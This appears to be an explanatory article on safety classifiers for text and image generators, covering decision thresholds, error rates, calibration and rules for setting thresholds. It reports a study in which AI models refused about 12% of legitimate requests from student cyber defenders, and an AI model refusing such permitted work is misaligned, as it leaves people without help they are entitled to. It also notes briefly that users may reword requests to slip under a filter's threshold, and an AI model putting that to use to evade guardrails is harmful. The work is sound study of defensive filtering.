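# Decision thresholds, no-guardrail baselines and residual risk for safety classifiers in generation systems

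## Scores, thresholds and the two ways a safety filter errs

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for violations of a written policy. Companies that run text and image generators use these classifiers to block some requests before the generator acts on them and some outputs before a user sees them. A classifier used this way is also called a guard model, guardrail or filter. The generator and all the checks around it make up the generation pipeline.

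The classifier gives each item a numerical score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be unsafe. The operator sets a decision threshold, and the system acts on every item that scores at or above it, usually by blocking the item. No real classifier separates safe from unsafe items perfectly, so the system errs in two ways: it passes some unsafe items and blocks some safe ones. Raising the threshold reduces the number of safe items blocked but lets more unsafe ones pass, and lowering it does the opposite.

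### One request through the pipeline

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the layers of safety checks around one current image generator. When a user asks for a picture, a language model first compares the request with the policy, and the system refuses requests that violate it. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal because it happens before the request reaches the image generator. If the request passes, a different model, trained to reason about text and images together, examines the prompt and any image the user has uploaded. It also examines them in combination to catch malicious edits. If it finds a violation, generation stops. Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and the same monitoring model checks it before the user sees it. This last check is the only one that examines the generated picture rather than predicting it from the request.

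A text pipeline has much the same layout, except that the generator's own trained refusal can also end a request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) distinguishes between training models to respond safely and adding further layers that detect unsafe inputs and outputs. A trained refusal comes from the generator's weights and reaches the user as an ordinary reply, with no threshold for an operator to adjust. An external classifier is a separate component, so an operator can move its threshold or switch it off without changing the generator. The two are slightly less distinct in some designs, which attach a small classifier to the generator's internal activations, but that classifier still produces its own score.

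According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of the model's "inherent safety". Developers can turn on a filter for each category of harm separately. When a filter blocks something, the developer's program receives an error code and no content, so the block is easy to distinguish from a refusal that the model wrote. Google keeps some protections, such as those for child safety, permanently on.

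Output checks run at different times. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails inspect a complete prompt or a complete response. Checking a complete response works well enough for images, although OpenAI also evaluates outputs step by step while its image and video systems are generating them. It is awkward for text because chat products show the answer word by word, so the user may have read it before the check finishes.

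Streaming guards address this by checking text as it is generated. The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies the prompt and then every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. *SentGuard* (2026) treats token-by-token checking and whole-response checking as two extremes. Checking every token minimizes delay, but it requires a guard call per token and the guard often judges a fragment. Checking the whole response gives the guard full context, but it cannot stop generation partway. *SentGuard* checks at the end of each sentence.

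The operator must also decide whether the user waits for the check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Amazon Bedrock. By default, Bedrock holds each chunk of text until the scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. This adds no delay, but the user may see some of the offending text.

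### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Commercial products often replace the raw score with a few named levels. Google sorts content into negligible, low, medium and high *probability* of being unsafe, and the developer chooses the lowest level to block. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four levels of *severity*: safe, low, medium and high. Google illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, one about a robot that punched the speaker and one about a robot that slashed the speaker up. The punch may get the higher probability, although many people would find the slashing more severe. A "medium" setting therefore means different things in the two products.

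Whatever the scale, each item has one of four outcomes, since it is either safe or unsafe and the filter either flags it or passes it. The table uses invented counts to compare one classifier at two thresholds on 1,000 outputs, 100 of which violate the policy.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 60 |
| Unsafe and passed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 40 |
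| Safe and flagged (false positives, FP) | 45 | 9 |
| Safe and passed (true negatives, TN) | 855 | 891 |
| Base rate: (TP + FN) / all items | 10% | 10% |
| Recall: TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 1% |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 64% | 87% |
| Flag rate: (TP + FP) / all items | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Residual rate: FN / all items | 2% | 4% |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the filter catches. Some papers instead report its complement, the miss rate. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of safe items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The base rate is the share of items that are unsafe before filtering. The flag rate is the share of all items that the filter stops, rightly or wrongly. The residual rate is the rate at which unsafe items still reach the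 user.

Most of the confusion comes from the denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the filter blocks, not the share of blocked items that are safe. At the lower threshold in the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 45 of the 125 blocked items, or 36%, are safe. The gap between the two figures widens as harmful items become rarer. The false-positive rate is also narrower than over-blocking, which means blocking or refusing requests that the policy allows, because over-blocking includes refusals that come from the generator's training rather than the filter.

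Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets through 20 more unsafe items and 36 more safe ones, without changing any scores or requiring retraining. Recall, the false-positive rate and the flag rate cannot rise when the threshold goes up, because no new items are flagged. Precision usually rises, which is how *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes the effect of its adjustable threshold, but it falls if the highest-scoring items are safe. High precision alone is little reassurance, because a guard can reach it while flagging only a small part of the unsafe content, as *TRACE* (2026) points out.

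An operating point is a pair of recall and false-positive rate, and it depends on the whole checking procedure, including how often the check runs. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, fed answers sentence by sentence to a guard called ResponseGuard and stopped each one when the score of the text so far reached 0.5. The guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, at a median point 7% of the way through, but it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. Some of these false positives result from repeated checking. A guard that runs after every sentence stops an answer if any of the partial texts reaches the threshold, so at a given threshold its recall and false-positive rate are both at least as high as those of a single check on the finished answer. Na chose this threshold for early interception, and a product with mostly benign traffic would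 need a higher one.

### Curves, and what a single figure leaves out

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots a classifier's false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its recall on the vertical, at every possible threshold. The invented filter's curve passes through (5%, 80%) and (1%, 60%). A better classifier has a curve closer to the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an area of 0.5.

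The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same sweep of thresholds. Here the two points are 64% precision at 80% recall and 87% at 60%. Unlike the ROC curve, this curve depends on the base rate, and random scores give an area roughly equal to that rate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, repeat the standard advice to prefer the precision-recall curve when safe items dominate, since an ROC curve can then look deceptively good.

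Benchmark tables usually report accuracy, the share of all items that the filter judges correctly, or F1, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), rather than curves. In the invented example, raising the threshold increases accuracy from 93.5% to 95.1% but doubles the number of unsafe items that get through. A filter that flagged nothing would have 90% accuracy. F1 is 0.71 at both thresholds, so it gives no basis for choosing between them, even though the lower threshold wrongly blocks five times as many safe items as the higher one.

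Real systems with similar accuracy can also make different errors. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, asked general-purpose language models to flag or pass about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B was right 82.7% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 84.7%. But Gemma flagged 27.2% of benign items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of benign items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones. *TWGuard* (2026) reports the false-positive rate alongside F1 because its developers found in deployment that false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

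F1 also depends on the threshold at which the evaluator computes it, usually 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, tests the effect of changing the threshold on three models. For two dedicated guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold around 0.1 and then declined, so F1 at 0.5 understates how well they can perform. The threshold barely affected the third, a general model without safety fine-tuning, which tended to over-flag. An area under the curve avoids the arbitrary choice of threshold, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports both the area, to measure how well the scores rank items, and F1 at 0.5, to measure practical performance. However, the area averages over thresholds that no operator would use, including those that block a third of all safe requests.

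A more direct measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the filter flags at most, say, 1% of safe items, then measures the share of unsafe items it still catches. Chegini and colleagues did this for a Llama-3-8B model that they had fine-tuned as a safety classifier. When the model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, its average recall over nine test sets was 76.9% at the default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall fell to 13.8%. Without written reasoning, the model was less accurate overall but had 40.0% recall at the same 1% rate. On HarmBench, one of the test sets, the reasoning version's recall fell from 89.0% at the default threshold to zero at the 1% rate.

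The cause was that reasoning pushed scores towards zero or one, so wrong verdicts scored as extremely as right ones and no threshold could separate them. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Na found the same pattern in a vision-language guard that reasons before giving a verdict. Its F1 on harmful responses was 76.56, against 77.31 for ResponseGuard, which does not reason. But 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, and at a 1% false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Two filters with nearly equal F1 can therefore differ greatly in how far their thresholds can usefully be moved. Na compared his own guard with only one rival, which would be thin evidence by itself, but the agreement with Chegini and colleagues makes it more convincing.

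### Classifier, threshold and policy

When people call a filter too strict or too weak, they may be talking about the classifier, the threshold or the policy. The classifier's quality is how well its scores separate unsafe items from safe ones, which the whole curve describes. Each threshold corresponds to one point on that curve. The policy is the written definition of "unsafe".

An operator can change the threshold and leave the rest of the filter as it is. Microsoft applies the same four harm categories to text and image models on its serverless service, but by default it blocks text at medium severity and above, and images at low severity and above. Google suggests that a video game developer might allow more content rated as dangerous in its dialogue, which also involves changing only the threshold.

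A change of policy can alter every error rate even when the classifier's scores and the threshold stay the same. Suppose the operator of the invented filter revises the policy so that 30 of the 45 safe items flagged at threshold 0.5 now count as violations, and nothing else is reclassified. True positives rise from 80 to 110 and false positives fall from 45 to 15. Precision rises from 64% to 88%, and recall from 80% to about 85%.

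A new policy often requires a new classifier. Developers of traditional classifiers label thousands of examples under the policy and train on the labels. OpenAI explains that the policy text is not an input to these models, so revising the policy means retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as input along with the content, so developers can revise it without retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better.

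ShieldGemma 9B shows how hard it can be to tell a poor classifier, a mismatched policy and an unsuitable threshold apart from the miss rate alone. In Hu's comparison, it missed 50.2% of harmful items. The classifier may be poor, but its policy also covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with a much broader list, and some of those items may be acceptable under ShieldGemma's own rules. The threshold may also have contributed, since ShieldGemma 9B is one of the two guards whose F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. To decide whether to replace such a guard or just adjust it, an operator needs items labelled under the operator's own policy and the guard's raw scores on them.

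## Rules for choosing a threshold

An operator with labelled items and raw scores can calculate the classifier's recall and false-positive rate at every threshold. The choice of threshold depends on these rates, but also on how bad each kind of error is, how common unsafe items are, and what happens to an item once the system flags it. Several rules for choosing a threshold are in use, and with the same classifier and traffic, one rule can produce more than a hundred times as many false flags as another.

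### The cost rule

Let C_FN be the cost of passing an unsafe item and C_FP the cost of blocking a safe one. Both are extra costs compared with the right decision on the same item, so right decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a particular item is unsafe. Blocking the item is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing it is a mistake only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

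p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. If the two are equally bad, the system should block at a probability of 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as bad, it should block at 0.1, and if 99 times as bad, at 0.01. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 and reads the score as a probability is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to. The ratio differs between categories of harm, so the threshold should too. For a mild category such as swearing in a tool for novelists, a wrongful block may be the worse error, and the threshold should then be above 0.5.

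This form of the rule requires a probability, and a raw score may not be one, which is the subject of the next section. An operator without probabilities can use measured rates instead. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate at some threshold, the expected cost per item is

π × (1 − R) × C_FN + (1 − π) × F × C_FP

and the best threshold is the one with the lowest total. On the ROC curve, this is the point where the slope equals ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN). The operator no longer needs calibrated scores but does need the base rate, which the first form already contains inside p.

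In practice, the harms from wrongful blocks and misses are hard to weigh because they have no natural common unit. A wrongful block takes some of a user's time and may lose the company a customer, while a miss may injure somebody who never used the product. It is often easier to compare two candidate thresholds, calculate the ratio of harms at which they are equally good, and ask whether the true ratio is plausibly higher or lower. For the invented filter above, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 let through 20 more unsafe items and 36 more safe ones. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss does more than 36/20 = 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

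### Ten million exchanges a day

In that filter's traffic, one item in ten was unsafe. Serious harms are usually much rarer. Suppose a chat product handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its operator is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 950 | 800 |
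| Harmful exchanges missed | 50 | 200 |
| False flags | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 44% |

Compared with B, A catches 150 more harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 9,000 more safe ones. A is the better choice only if one miss does more harm than about 60 false flags (9,000/150).

The choice between A and B depends on the exchanges that A flags and B passes. There are about 9,150 of these, of which 150 are harmful, or about 1 in 61 (1.6%). Flagging them is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 60 times as bad as a false flag. The cost rule gives the same answer, because C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) equals 1/61 when C_FN is 60 times C_FP. A's overall precision of 9% can suggest that a ratio of about ten is enough, but that figure is misleading here because most of A's correct flags are ones that B would also make.

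The same arithmetic applies to having no filter. Going from no filter to B catches 800 harmful exchanges for about 1,000 false flags, so B is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.25 times as bad as a false flag. For the move from B to A to be worthwhile, that ratio must be nearly fifty times higher. Reasons for having a filter may therefore be far from enough to justify a strict one.

The break-even ratio also depends on the base rate. If only 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, A would catch 15 more than B for the same 9,000 extra false flags, so choosing A would be justified only if a miss were at least as bad as 600 false flags. With 10,000 harmful exchanges, the ratio would be about 6. An operator who has decided how bad a miss is relative to a false flag can still choose the wrong threshold by misjudging how common the harm is.

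### Budgets, floors and a single index

Many operators limit the rate of one type of error so that they don't have to estimate how harmful each type is. With a false-positive budget, the operator sets the highest acceptable false-positive rate and then maximises recall within that limit. The idea comes from statistical testing. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one most likely to detect a real effect ranks observations by how much likelier they are under one hypothesis than under the other. A safety classifier's scores approximate such a ranking. Once the classifier is fixed, the operator maximises recall by lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate reaches the limit.

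To set a false-positive budget of 0.1%, the operator scores 100,000 ordinary safe items and sets the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. If there are no ties, the filter flags exactly 100 of them. The method needs no harmful examples, so it is useful when they are scarce or illegal to hold. It also needs no base rate or judgement of how bad each kind of error is. But it doesn't measure recall. Chegini and colleagues held a reasoning classifier to a 1% false-positive rate, and it missed most of the harmful items.

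With a recall floor, the operator fixes the lowest acceptable recall and takes the highest threshold that reaches it, which gives the fewest false positives. For a floor of 90% on 1,000 harmful items, the threshold is the 900th highest score among those items. The items need to resemble the harmful ones the product will receive. A threshold set on last year's examples may not reach the floor on this year's requests.

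An operator who imposes both limits may find that no threshold meets them. In the ten-million example, a floor of 90% rules out B and a budget of 0.05% rules out A. A threshold between A and B may meet both limits. If none does, the operator has to relax a limit or find a better classifier.

Budgets and floors also weigh misses against false flags, but they leave the weights unstated. An operator who chooses A over B because the budget is 0.1% is acting as if a miss were at least 60 times as bad as a false flag. If harmful exchanges later become ten times rarer while the classifier's error rates stay the same, the budget still leads to A, but that choice now makes sense only if a miss is at least 600 times as bad. Under the cost rule, the operator would reconsider the threshold when the base rate changed.

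Two other common rules combine the errors into one number and select the threshold that maximises it. Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is recall minus the false-positive rate. On the ROC curve, it is a point's height above the diagonal that random scores would produce. It gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, regardless of how many items each represents. When half the items are harmful, maximising the index amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad. In the ten-million example, one point of recall is 10 harmful exchanges and one point of false positives is about 100,000 safe ones, so maximising the index amounts to treating a miss as being as bad as about 10,000 false flags.

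Threshold A has an index of 0.949 and B has an index of 0.800, so A ranks higher. A third threshold, C, with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, would rank above both with an index of 0.96. Moving from A to C would catch 30 more harmful exchanges a day but wrongly flag about 190,000 more safe ones, or more than 6,000 for each extra catch.

When harm is rare, maximising F1 tends to raise the threshold instead. F1 equals 2TP / (flagged items + harmful items). Flagging one more item that has probability p of being harmful adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2p to the numerator. F1 therefore rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold on p is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. In the ten-million example, F1 is 0.16 at A and 0.57 at B. If 0.57 is the highest value on the curve, the threshold on p is about 0.29, which is what the cost rule would give if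 a miss were 2.5 times as bad as a false flag. For the same classifier and traffic, the previous index implies a ratio of about 10,000.

F1 also depends on the mix of items in the test set. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, A would score 0.97 and B 0.89. A developer who tunes a filter for F1 on such a benchmark and then deploys it on ordinary traffic is using a threshold that does not maximize F1 on that traffic.

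### When people review the flags

In some systems, a flag sends the item to a human reviewer, so the number of reviews staff can complete limits the number of flags. A team that can review 2,000 items a day could handle B, which produces about 1,800 flags in total, but not A, which produces nearly 11,000. To choose a threshold this way, the operator needs only the scores on live traffic, not labels. The operator can also do without a fixed threshold by ranking items by score and having reviewers work down from the top. The effective threshold is then the score at which the day's capacity runs out.

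A cap of this kind works poorly when harm increases. If the number of harmful exchanges doubles to 2,000, B flags about 2,600 items, and the team must raise the threshold and accept lower recall to stay within its cap of 2,000 flags. The cost rule would favour a lower threshold in that case, because each flag is more likely to be correct.

The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rule | What the operator must have | Choice between A and B |
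|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | The cost ratio, and either probabilities or measured rates with the base rate | A if a miss costs more than about 60 false flags, otherwise B |
| False-positive budget | Scores on typical safe items | A for a budget of 0.1%, B for 0.01% |
| Recall floor | Scores on typical harmful items | A for a floor of 90%, B for 80% |
| Youden's index | Labelled items of both kinds, in any proportion | A |
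| F1 | Labelled items in the proportions of live traffic | B |
| Review cap | Scores on live traffic and the number of reviews available | B for 2,000 reviews a day, A for 11,000 |

Youden's index and F1 are convenient for comparing classifiers in a paper, but they are poor ways to set a product's threshold because their formulas fix the cost ratio regardless of the product's actual costs. The budget and the cap are easier to apply than the cost rule, and they are reasonable when their limits reflect a real constraint, such as the number of complaints a support team can handle. The operator should still calculate the cost ratio implied by the chosen threshold and check that it is plausible.

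### A zero-miss threshold on 100 harmful items

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied two of these rules to three classifiers that they trained to detect toxic text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored 100 harmful and 100 benign items with each classifier. One threshold maximised Youden's index. The other, which they call pessimistic, was the lowest score that any harmful item received, so the classifier missed none of them, which is a recall floor of 100%. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

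| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful items caught (of 100) | Benign items flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden, 0.48 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | Zero misses, 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | Youden, 0.37 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Zero misses, 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both, 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful items meant flagging 53 more benign ones, or about four for each extra catch. That ratio comes from a set in which half the items were harmful. At the base rate of the ten-million example, the same change in rates would catch 140 more harmful exchanges a day and wrongly flag 5.3 million more safe ones, or about 38,000 for each extra catch. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three, the two rules gave the same threshold. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends partly on how well the classifier separates harmful items from benign ones.

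The zero-miss thresholds, set on the first 100 harmful items, missed some items in a larger set. Kezins and colleagues also scored 10,000 harmful items and found scores as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B, all below those thresholds. Catching every item would mean lowering Llama-3.1-8B's threshold from 0.80 to 0.003. The lowest-scoring harmful item alone determines a zero-miss threshold, and a larger sample will usually contain one that scores lower. One benign item mislabelled as harmful can also lower the threshold. A floor of 95% or 99% is less sensitive to individual items, but it also requires an adequate sample.

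*Beyond Red-Teaming* aimed mainly to replace sampling with a mathematical guarantee. The researchers fitted bell-shaped distributions to the classifiers' internal representations of the 10,000 harmful items and calculated what share of each distribution would score above the threshold. For BERT, this share was 55% at the Youden threshold, well below the 86% recall on the test items, and 100% at the zero-miss threshold. For GPT-2 it rose from 90% to 98%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was 80%. The calculation shows how sensitive BERT is to the choice of threshold, but the 100% describes the fitted distribution and does not guarantee that BERT will catch every harmful item. At least one of the items used to fit that distribution scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13.

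### Comparing two classifiers at equal detections

Thresholds also matter when comparing classifiers, because a new classifier can look better just because its threshold was set more favorably. One way to avoid this is to set both classifiers to catch the same number of harmful items and compare their false flags. OpenAI did roughly this for a classifier it released on 16 November 2026 to find previously unidentified images that may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also estimated that the new classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be right.

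The 48% drop in flags and the doubling of precision are the same finding. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92. Neither figure gives the actual precision or recall. Precision might have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%, and the existing tool might find most of the abusive images or only half.

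If the new tool really does detect as many abusive images as the old one, the whole drop in flags comes from innocent images. False flags therefore fall by at least 48%, and by more if the old tool was reasonably precise. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, and the new one flags 520, of which 200 are abusive. False flags then fall from 800 to 320, or by 60%, which is a substantial improvement for people who have to look at such images. The comparison is the developer's own estimate. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* attributes it to early internal evaluations, although The Indian Express (2026) attributes it to tests with partners.

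The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers offline and online evaluation separately and includes a section on understanding precision in the online evaluation. Precision needs explaining because it depends on the share of abusive material a platform receives, even when the classifier and threshold stay the same. A classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 44% where one image in 1,000 is abusive, and about 7% where one in 10,000 is.

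The three results from early partners measure different quantities. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is precision at a high threshold on one company's traffic. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* gives the 72% for the classifier's alerts in general, which makes it sound like a property of the product. The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on its rules for bans. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall on one type of material.

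Flags from this classifier are meant to lead to human review, and its scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first. Organisations get free access only if they can review flagged content and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Review makes a false flag less harmful to the person who uploaded the image, because someone checks the image before reporting it. But each false flag takes up reviewers' time, so reviewing capacity limits how low the threshold can be set.

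Average recall can hide large differences between groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the card's other racial groups. The full test set could meet a recall floor of, say, 80% while the classifier missed nearly four in ten images in one group. Lowering the threshold for everyone would raise recall in that group but also add false flags, so the better remedy is a classifier that scores those images more accurately. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, since organisations need such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. Other developers of these classifiers do not publish model cards, so outsiders cannot tell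 whether their products do better.

### The argument for strict thresholds

For a few kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons, a developer may set a very strict threshold, meaning a low one that blocks many safe requests along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example of filters for this kind of harm. The argument for strictness has four premises:

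1. The harm is extreme.
2. A wrongful block is cheap.
3. The filter stops people who could actually do the harm.
4. Those people have no easy substitute for the system.

The first two premises set the costs in the cost rule. The other two are needed because C_FN is the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that blocking this particular exchange would have prevented it. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as a billion false flags. If one block in a million prevents it, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags on average, and threshold A in the ten-million example is easily justified. If one block in 100 million does, a miss is as bad as 10 false flags, and B is better. If one in a billion does, a miss is only as bad as one false flag, and even B is not worth using.

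Extreme harm can justify a strict threshold if the policy is drafted narrowly, so that a typical violation really is dangerous. Under a broader policy, the worst case may be extreme but most violations are not. For example, a policy against helping with biological weapons may also cover a student's question about how a pathogen spreads, and answering it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The cost assigned to a false negative, C_FN, should also be large but finite, because as it grows the cost rule's threshold falls towards zero and the system ends up blocking everything. The extreme harm of the worst case therefore does not justify a strict threshold across a product's whole safety policy.

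A wrongful block is a minor annoyance to most users, but wrongful blocks disproportionately affect people whose legitimate work resembles the harm, such as biologists and security staff. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell and colleagues at Scale Labs, 2026) analysed 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was an error. Models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, including 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about log analysis. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

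The 12.2% counts refusals by the models themselves, not blocks by a separate classifier, so it is not an estimate of any filter's false-positive rate. The study also did not measure the time that defenders lost. Still, a classifier that responds to the same vocabulary could make the same mistakes, and they would barely change its overall false-positive rate. Suppose 5,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges come from defenders and the filter wrongly flags 12.2% of those. That makes 610 false flags, fewer than the roughly 1,000 that threshold B allows, so the operator could meet a budget of 0.01% while blocking about one in eight of the defenders' requests.

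Supporters of a strict threshold can reply that a biologist's lost afternoon matters little compared with a pandemic, and that the developer can exempt verified professionals. The exemption has to come from outside the conversation. When Campbell and his colleagues removed statements of authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so claiming to be a legitimate defender seems to have made refusal more likely. Campbell recommends that systems treat authorisation as a separate signal instead of as text in the prompt. The second premise is fairly strong if the developer provides such access, but otherwise it is weak for the people whom the filter affects most.

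Recall on a benchmark may overstate how well a filter protects against people who could do the harm. A skilled and determined person may word a request so that it scores low, or may not need the model's help, so the filter could catch mostly curious or careless people. However, the model's help may matter most to people who intend harm but lack some of the skill, and these people may also be less able to get round a filter. A low threshold may also catch some requests whose wording has lowered the score without making it negligible. Both arguments are plausible, but an operator cannot confirm either from recall on ordinary test items. The relevant figure is recall among people who are trying to get past the filter, and it may be far lower.

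A strict threshold is easier to justify when the people it blocks have no easy substitute. If the same information is available from a textbook, a competitor's product or a model that anyone can download and run without a filter, a block prevents little harm, and the classifier still wrongly blocks some requests. The usual reply is that substitutes are worse, because a book can't answer follow-up questions or find the mistake in a procedure, and a weaker model may get the important step wrong. This reply depends on the gap between the filtered system and the best unfiltered one, so it weakens as freely available models improve. A developer may also argue that if every company pointed to the others' products, none would filter anything, but that supports a rule binding all developers more than it supports a strict threshold at one of them.

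The third and fourth premises multiply the harm, so a very large harm can make up for considerable doubt about either. It can't do so if the probability that a block makes a difference is close to zero. The argument is strongest when the blocked category is a narrow set of mass-casualty weapons, the system is much more capable than its unfiltered rivals, and professionals have a working way to get access. It is much weaker for cyber security in general, where attackers have other tools and wrongful blocks can hinder defenders.

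## Whether a classifier's score is a probability

Under the cost rule, an operator blocks an item when its probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold that depends on the costs of the two errors. Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, which looks like this probability. The score is calibrated if it can be used as one, so that about 80% of items scored 0.8 are unsafe. Guard models' scores are often not calibrated. Whether this matters depends on the rule the operator uses.

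### How a guard language model produces a score

Many guards are language models that read a conversation with an instruction to classify it and then generate the word "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. To get a score, the operator takes the logits of the two label tokens and ignores all the others:

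score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

If the logits are 5 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", the score is 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1), or 0.88. Logits of 12 and 10 would give the same score, because the score depends only on the difference between them. That difference, here 2, is the natural logarithm of the odds that the item is unsafe, so the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1.

Some guards compute a score differently. ResponseGuard, which Na built, compares its internal representation of the exchange with a few learned reference vectors for safe content and a few for harmful content, instead of generating a label. It then converts the difference in similarity into a score with the same formula.

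The formula always returns two numbers that add up to 1, but neither is necessarily a probability in the sense the cost rule requires. The only way to check is to compare the scores with labels.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It works with confidence, which is the probability the guard gives to whichever label it favours, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe". The evaluator sorts items into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of items:

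ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. An invented example with 1,000 items and three bins:

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

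The ECE is 0.095. This guard is overconfident in every bin, and most of the error comes from the top bin because it holds most of the items.

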